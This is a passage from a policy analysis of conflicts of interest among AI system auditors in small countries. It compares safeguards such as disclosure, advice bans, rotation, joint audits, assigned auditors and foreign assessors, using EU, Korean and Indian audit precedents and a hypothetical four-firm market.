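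The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. Grading audits this way could help when experts are scarce, because a developer could start with a limited audit that a small team can complete, and readers would know that it was limited. Under the White House accord, by contrast, a two-week review and a year-long investigation could both count as hiring an external auditor.

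AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared minimum helps evaluators that depend on a few large developers, because an evaluator that insists on better access alone risks losing the work to a more accommodating competitor. The developer gains less by switching if all the credible evaluators insist on the same terms. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can still hire a firm that has not adopted it.

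## Safeguards tested on a market of four firms

A small state can write stricter rules than the ones American companies now follow, but each rule that excludes a tied auditor also removes one of the handful of firms a deployer can choose from. In the four-firm example, each firm has a 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given deployer, which leaves 31% of deployers with at most one eligible auditor. The tie rates are invented, so the percentages below are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting what would happen in a real country.

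### Disclosure, and the ban on auditing one's own work

Disclosure excludes no assessor, and it is the only safeguard left for the 6% of deployers that have ties to all four firms. According to Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2026), a bulletin on auditing rules, Korea recently extended its disclosure rules to cover advice that companies buy from consulting firms in their auditor's network, in addition to advice from the auditor itself. Companies must report the date, content, length and fee of each contract, and include work that reaches the network through a subcontractor. A small country could require the same of its AI deployers. It could also list each assessor's clients in a public register, which California's planned registry does not do.

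Disclosure allowed researchers to find the bias of India's rating agencies, which they could not have done otherwise, but it did not eliminate that bias. In a four-firm market, disclosure would also let the regulator replace the invented 50% with a real figure before deciding which firms to exclude.

A ban on auditing one's own work removes the most direct form of self-review and excludes relatively few firms. Suppose half of all ties come from work on the system that needs an audit. Each firm then has a 25% chance of exclusion, and 5% of deployers have at most one eligible auditor, compared with 31% if every tie disqualifies a firm. Nobody has run a trial of this ban, but a small country hardly needs one, because the ban excludes so few firms and auditors find it hard to report that their own advice failed.

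The ban should cover the whole firm and last as long as the design stays in use.

### Wider bans on advice and on drafting firms

A ban on selling any advice to an auditee also addresses the auditor's hope of a future consulting contract. If all the ties in the example come from advice, the ban leaves 31% of deployers with at most one auditor. Deployers can lower that figure by buying all their advice from the same two firms, so a government should announce the ban a year or two before it applies.

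A stricter version makes each firm choose between advising and auditing, as the international standard for certifiers of management systems does. This may leave deployers with more choice, even though fewer firms audit. If two of the four firms choose auditing, every deployer has two auditors that sell no advice to anyone. But income from audits alone may not support two firms, and Malta's register shows how quickly auditors can disappear. If the state excludes one of the two because it drafted the rules, every deployer has the same auditor.

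The evidence for a full ban on advice is moderate. It comes mainly from India's credit ratings, because the Norwegian study of audit fees did not test advice separately.

Excluding the firm that drafted the rules raises the share with at most one eligible auditor from 31% to 50%. That is a large reduction in choice for a safeguard with little evidence behind it, since nobody has measured whether firms audit differently against rules they wrote. A government can avoid most of this reduction by hiring a drafter from abroad, which keeps all four local firms available. If it must use a local firm, it could limit the exclusion to the parts that firm wrote, so that a firm that drafted the fairness test could still audit a hospital's data security.

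### Caps on fees and on dependence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) is the best-known model for limiting how much an auditor earns from one client. It covers the auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The regulation bans a long list of services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial controls, and caps fees for the rest. Once an auditor has sold a client permitted services for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over those three years. If a bank paid 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 for its audits, an average of 100,000, the auditor may sell it up to 70,000 of permitted services in the following year.

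A second rule limits dependence on one client. If a client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. The committee then considers whether another auditor should review the work before the report comes out. If the client's share of the fees stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue for up to two more years.

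The 15% threshold is hard to meet in a small market. A firm that earns all its income from equal-sized clients needs at least seven of them, so that each supplies 14.3% of its income. Four such firms need 28 clients between them. If the country has only twelve deployers that need an audit each year, the average firm gets a third of its income from each of three clients. A large accounting firm would pass easily because it has other business, so the rule favours diversified firms over specialists. Diversified firms are also more likely to have sold the deployer other services.

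Another problem with copying the rule for AI is that an audit committee has some reason to protect the shareholders who own the company, but much less reason to protect an applicant whom the bank refused. A country that adopts the 15% rule for AI assessors should therefore send the warning to the regulator and let the regulator decide.

Poland's audit regulator, PANA, explains in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014* (2026) that the 70% cap on non-audit fees is meant to reduce the auditor's economic dependence on the client. The cap seems to change what firms sell. According to ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive*, 234 audited companies were above the cap in 2015, and more than half had brought their non-audit fees below it by 2018. The study concludes that the EU reform made auditors more independent but did not increase competition as intended, and that the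 Big Four kept their high market share. However, lower non-audit fees do not prove that audits are more honest, so the evidence for setting the cap at exactly 70% is weak.

### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period lets a tied firm become eligible again, and its length matters in a small market. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of advising a given deployer in any year, whatever happened the year before. With a one-year wait, 20% of firms are ineligible at any time. This rises to 1 − 0.8² = 36% with a two-year wait and 49% with a three-year wait.

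| Cooling-off period | Chance that a firm is ineligible | Deployers with at most one eligible auditor |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20% | 3% |
| Two years | 36% | 14% |
| Three years | 49% | 29% |

The increase would be less steep with real clients, who tend to return to the same adviser. Still, the table suggests combining a short wait after ordinary advice with the ban on auditing one's own work for as long as that work is in use. The one-year and two-year periods come from Malta's draft, California's law and the certification standards, none of which includes a measurement to support its number.

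Rotation is meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with their clients. The EU regulation limits an audit firm to ten years with the same client and then bars it for four. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if it hires more than one auditor. Lead audit partners may serve at most seven years and must then wait three before returning.

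In the four-firm market, a deployer that must replace its auditor has a 50% chance of having at most one eligible candidate, or 75% if the drafter is also ineligible. The EU regulation calls for an audit committee to recommend at least two candidates when it appoints a new auditor, and most deployers in that position could not. Two firms could in principle take turns, but each would know the other was coming back and might review the other's old reports leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

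Rotating the lead auditor within a firm takes far fewer resources than switching firms because it requires only two people at the same firm who understand the client's kind of system. However, the new lead auditor still works for an employer that wants to keep the client.

The evidence on compulsory rotation of audit firms is mostly opinion. In ECMI's study, audit committee members, and to a lesser extent auditors, thought rotation had improved quality, independence and competition. Auditors have more to gain from criticising the rule than audit committees have from praising it, but neither group measured how many errors the new auditors found.

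### Joint audits

In a joint audit, two firms examine the same organisation and sign one report. The EU regulation encourages this, partly to strengthen auditors' scepticism and partly to help smaller firms develop by working alongside larger ones. The second benefit would appeal to a country trying to train its own AI assessors. But each deployer needs two eligible firms at the same time, and 31% of deployers do not have two. That share rises to 50% if the drafter is excluded.

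The benefit depends on how the firms share the work. In the earlier comparison of assessors, a tied local firm found and reported 49% of faults and an unassisted foreign firm 47.5%. If both firms examine the whole system and either can report a fault, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.51 × 0.525, or 73%. If each examines half the system, they report 48% of faults on average, about the same as either firm alone.

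*Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, from the French audit authority H2A, records that some French joint audits had been inefficient because the two auditors split the work unevenly. Denmark's joint audit rules, since repealed, did not specify how to divide the work.

Joint audits also cost more. Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA's Call for a Joint Audit* cites a 2012 estimate by the consultancy London Economics that they raise fees by 25% to 32%. The two firms are probably dividing most of the work, since repeating all of it would come closer to doubling the fee. The CFO's *Joint audits* describes research in which French companies, which must have two auditors, paid more than British and Italian ones without any sign of better audits. France differs from Britain and Italy in other ways, but the comparison gives a small country little reason to require joint audits in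 general. They make more sense for a few systems that affect a great many people, with both firms testing the most important claims.

### Korea's assigned auditors

Korea has tried assignment on a far larger scale than Gujarat, with company auditors, but without pooled payment or back-checks.

For many years Korean regulators chose auditors only for particular companies, such as those with accounting problems or those about to list on the stock exchange. Since 2019 they have also applied "periodic designation", under which a company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that regulators came to choose the auditors of about half of listed companies under the two schemes combined, and that there were 27 grounds for choosing a company's auditor outside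 the periodic scheme.

Researchers disagree about whether the audits improved. Most measure "discretionary accruals", the part of a company's reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and a statistical model cannot explain from the company's business. Large discretionary accruals may mean managers are manipulating the accounts.

*Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found smaller discretionary accruals at companies with assigned auditors than at companies that chose their own. But regulators had assigned auditors to many of these companies because something was wrong, so the two groups already differed. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) addressed this by comparing the same companies in periods with and without an assigned auditor. It found no improvement on any of four measures, including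 audit hours and how often the auditor qualified its opinion. This comparison is more convincing, although a company's circumstances may also change between periods.

The periodic scheme should give clearer results because it reaches companies on a timetable, not only when they are in trouble. Kim and Kim found in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* that the scheme was associated with better reporting, measured mainly by whether companies smoothed their profits from year to year. The effect varied with the type of auditor. Companies have objected to this measure, arguing in Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* that lower accruals may only show that assigned auditors reject legitimate alternatives and insist on the most conventional treatment.

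According to a survey by an association of listed companies, reported in Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden*, the average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million within about five years. The same reform introduced standard audit hours and stricter rules on internal controls, so assignment did not cause the whole increase. But a Korean company with an assigned auditor cannot switch to another, and the regulator does not pay the bill, so the auditor can ask for a high fee. Gujarat avoided this problem with a flat fee paid from a common pool.

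Problems have also appeared when companies regain the freedom to choose their auditors. The accountants' professional body wants action against firms that win clients by cutting fees too far, according to the newspaper Financial News (2026), and the news site Newsway (2026) reports that the regulator will examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours fell sharply. Korean research found no significant difference in audit quality between companies that changed auditors because designation ended and companies that changed for other reasons. That comparison cannot show whether audits got worse in both groups. The regulator will reconsider periodic designation from scratch starting in 2027, according to the newspaper Edaily (2026).

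Even Korea has few firms that can audit its biggest companies. Regulators sort audit firms into four groups by staff numbers and ability to pay damages, and only the top group may be assigned to listed companies with assets of 2 trillion won or more. The news agency NSP (2026) describes a proposal to let some second-tier firms be assigned to companies worth up to 5 trillion won. They would need a quality score of at least 95% of the top group's average, among other conditions, and one person in the industry thought this bar was too high for the proposal to change much. A small country could similarly start new assessors on lower-stakes assignments, such as clinics, before it assigns them to banks.

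In the four-firm market with the drafter excluded, a regulator can choose at random between eligible firms for only half of all deployers. Another 37.5% have one eligible firm, so everyone knows the result in advance, and 12.5% have none. Pooled payment is easier to arrange. If 40 deployers each need a yearly audit and the average cost is 50,000, the pool needs 2 million a year. Ten large deployers could pay 140,000 each and thirty small ones 20,000 each, so small deployers such as village clinics would not have to pay the full price.

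### Two foreign assessors

Foreign assessors add firms to the draw without adding many ties. Suppose the state approves two, each with a 10% chance of a tie to a given deployer. The drafter is still ineligible, so three local firms remain. With those three alone, half of all deployers have at most one eligible auditor. Once the foreign firms are added, that share depends on how many of the three local firms are free of ties.

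| Local firms without ties | Chance | What must happen abroad for the deployer to have at most one auditor | Chance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 = 12.5% | At least one foreign firm has a tie | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 2.375% |
| One | 3/8 = 37.5% | Both foreign firms have ties | 0.1² = 1% | 0.375% |
| Two or three | 4/8 = 50% | Impossible | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | | 2.75% |

Adding two foreign assessors cuts the share of deployers with at most one eligible auditor from 50% to 2.75%. Adding two local firms instead, each with a 50% chance of a tie, would cut it only to about 19%. Foreign assessors help large deployers most. If a big bank has an 80% chance of a tie to each local firm, they cut its chance of having at most one eligible auditor from 90% to 10%. They also make rotation more practical. For a deployer that may use neither the drafter nor its previous auditor, the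 same chance falls from 75% to 5%.

These results assume that the foreign firms accept every request. If each turns down half of them, perhaps because it is busy at home, the share is 21% instead of 2.75%. Approving two firms from the same international networks as the local ones would also weaken the effect, because they would share many of the local firms' ties. A state could deal with refusals by paying the foreign firms a retainer for a guaranteed number of weeks each year.

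The arithmetic shows how much choice foreign assessors add, but not how well they audit without local knowledge. No study described here compares foreign and local AI assessors on the same system.

### What a public audit body could do

The state could also do some audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes to work out when the state should do so. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU.

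The proposed method for choosing an auditor has three steps. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, based on the possible harm to outsiders, how well anyone understands the risk, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify the company's claims. If the audit is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. The second step is to assess efficiency by considering who has or could acquire the staff, skills and access, and how many audits there are to do. The third is to choose an auditor based on the first two steps. In the cases examined, public bodies did more of the work where audits were critical and a few companies dominated the industry.

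For the most advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that involve dangerous capabilities, sensitive information and access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle governance, most security checks and standard performance tests, under public supervision. A small state that followed this advice would let private assessors test a bank's loan model, because the tests are fairly standard. It might do its own testing of software that detects cyberattacks on the power grid.

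A very small country would struggle to staff a public auditor of advanced AI. American regulators in the study had about 1,800 people working on aircraft audits and 1,200 on medical devices, but fewer than 30 on company accounts, where private firms do the audits. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body heavily involved in auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. A country of half a million people has about 1/700 of the American population, so its proportional share of 300 posts would be less than half of one, while examining a single threat could take up to a dozen people.

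Stein and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are rough. They describe who does the auditing now in the nine regimes and assume that an arrangement suited to an industry's conditions is likely to be effective, but they did not measure whether any of the regimes worked well. They also studied audits of developers, while most small countries will mainly check organisations that bought their AI from others.

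A smaller public team could still be useful. If it repeated eight of the 40 audits done each year, and each repeat took two people three weeks, the work would take 48 person-weeks, or about one full-time post. Two or three more people could keep the list of ties, assign auditors and store copies of the audited models. If the team could also do a full audit when necessary, and never had a tie, the share of deployers with at most one eligible auditor would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

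The public body would have conflicts of its own. It could not credibly audit a state hospital's software if it reported to the minister who bought that software, and it should not audit against rules that its own staff wrote. Hiring would also be difficult. If four firms employ six specialists each, a public team of three takes an eighth of the country's experts, and a firm that loses all three may close.

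### The safeguards compared

The third column gives the number of eligible firms a deployer needs for the safeguard to work. Unless a row mentions the drafter, the percentages are for all four local firms.

| Safeguard | Conflict it removes | Eligible firms needed | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | None directly, but outsiders can see the ties | 1, which may have ties | Paperwork and less client confidentiality | Good that it exposes bias, poor that it stops it |
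| Ban on auditing one's own work | Self-review | 1 | 5% of deployers have at most one auditor | Strong reasoning, little measurement |
| Ban on selling any advice to auditees | Self-review, and the hope of advisory fees | 1 | The share is 31%, and firms lose income | Moderate, from credit ratings |
| Bar on firms that drafted the rules | Auditing against one's own criteria | 1 | The share rises from 31% to 50% | Weak |
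| Caps on advisory fees and dependence | Self-interest | 1 | Specialist firms need at least seven equal clients | Weak on honesty, better on fees |
| Cooling-off period | Recent advice or employment | 1 | The share is 3% after one year and 14% after two | Weak on the right length |
| Rotation of firms | Familiarity | 2 over time | The share is 50% when the auditor changes, and the new firm must learn the system | Weak, mostly opinions |
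| Joint audits | Reliance on one firm's judgement | 2 at once | Fees rise by about a quarter to a third | Weak, with no clear gain in quality |
| Assigned auditors, pooled payment and back-checks | Self-interest and intimidation | 2 for a real draw | A levy and regulator's staff | Strong in Gujarat, mixed for assignment alone in Korea |
| Two foreign assessors | Local business and personal ties | No local firm | Travel, translation and weaker supervision | Clear gain in choice, little evidence on quality |
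| Public audit body | Commercial self-interest | No private firm | Salaries, and experts taken from private firms | Descriptive only |

No single safeguard covers all the conflicts. For example, an assigned auditor may have designed the system, and a foreign auditor may still want the client's next contract.

### Should small countries have lighter rules?

One argument for lighter rules is that if every qualified firm has a conflict of interest, a strict law produces no audit, and someone refused a loan may be better off with a conflicted auditor than with none. Strict rules can also reduce the supply of auditors. New Zealand lost many of its small audit firms after it introduced licensing, and its inspections raised fees most for the smallest companies. A supporter of lighter rules might add that a dishonest assessor has more to lose in a country where everyone in the field would hear about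 it.

EU law accepts part of this argument. The 2014 regulation excuses smaller listed companies from the full procedure for selecting an auditor, because the cost could be out of proportion to their size. National authorities may be allowed to waive the 70% cap for an auditor for up to two years, and they may extend an auditor's maximum term by up to two years. Small credit rating agencies can ask for relief from some internal controls.

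Exemptions would go mostly to the deployers with the closest ties to the audit firms, because those that cannot find an independent auditor are mostly the ones that have bought advice from every firm. In the version of the example with large and small deployers, 82% of the large ones have at most one eligible auditor, compared with 3% of the small ones. If the state exempted every deployer with at most one, 97% of the exemptions would go to large deployers. A bank could also qualify on purpose by giving each firm a small consulting contract.

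The reply is convincing against a general exemption from the rules on ties, but much less so against relief from paperwork, because skipping a formal tender doesn't make a clinic's auditor less independent. The EU's treatment of savings banks and cooperatives shows a middle course. In some member states these organisations must use the audit association they belong to, which looks like a very close tie. The regulation lets those states exempt them from its rules, but the association must be non-profit and must still follow basic principles of independence. The exemption removes one protection where another exists, since members cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

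A small state could apply the same principle to AI audits. If a deployer has no eligible auditor, the regulator could let a tied firm do the work for one year, publish the exemption and the reason for it, and have a foreign assessor repeat the tests on anything the firm designed. This costs more than a simple waiver, but it gives the deployer a reason to keep at least one firm free of ties next time. No study has compared small countries with light and strict independence rules, so the choice rests on this reasoning and on the cases from other industries.

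### An order for adopting them

The state should begin by requiring auditors to disclose their client lists, ideally a year before any audit becomes compulsory. The lists would show how many deployers have fewer than two eligible auditors, and whether the problem is concentrated among a few banks and hospitals. The ban on auditing one's own work can start at the same time, because it excludes few firms and advisers can plan around it. If the government has not yet drafted its rules, it should look for a foreign drafter now, so that it does not later need to exclude a local one from auditing.

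The state should then approve at least two foreign assessors and agree on their terms, including insurance, access to working papers and a minimum number of weeks. Doing this before the duty begins avoids a queue like the one for medical device certificates. The state should ban assessors from giving any advice to auditees only once most deployers have two eligible auditors, and the ban should include a cooling-off period of a year or two. It could set a threshold for the ban in advance, such as fewer than 5% of deployers having at most one eligible auditor, and use the disclosed lists to check whether it has been met.

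The next step should be to introduce assignment, pooled payment and back-checks together. They could apply first to the ten or so deployers whose systems affect the most people, since a small regulator can manage that many draws and will learn what an audit ought to cost. If private and foreign firms still leave gaps, the staff who do the back-checks could later become a public audit body.

Caps on how much a firm depends on one client can wait until the market has enough clients for a specialist firm to meet them, but from the start firms should report any client that provides more than 15% of their fee income. Joint audits are worth trying on one or two important systems, perhaps with a foreign firm and a new local one. Lead auditors can rotate after seven years, but compulsory changes of firm should be introduced last. If 40 deployers hire their first auditor in the same year under a ten-year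 limit, they will all need a new one in the same year too. The state can prevent this by varying the length of the first contracts so that about four deployers change firms each year.
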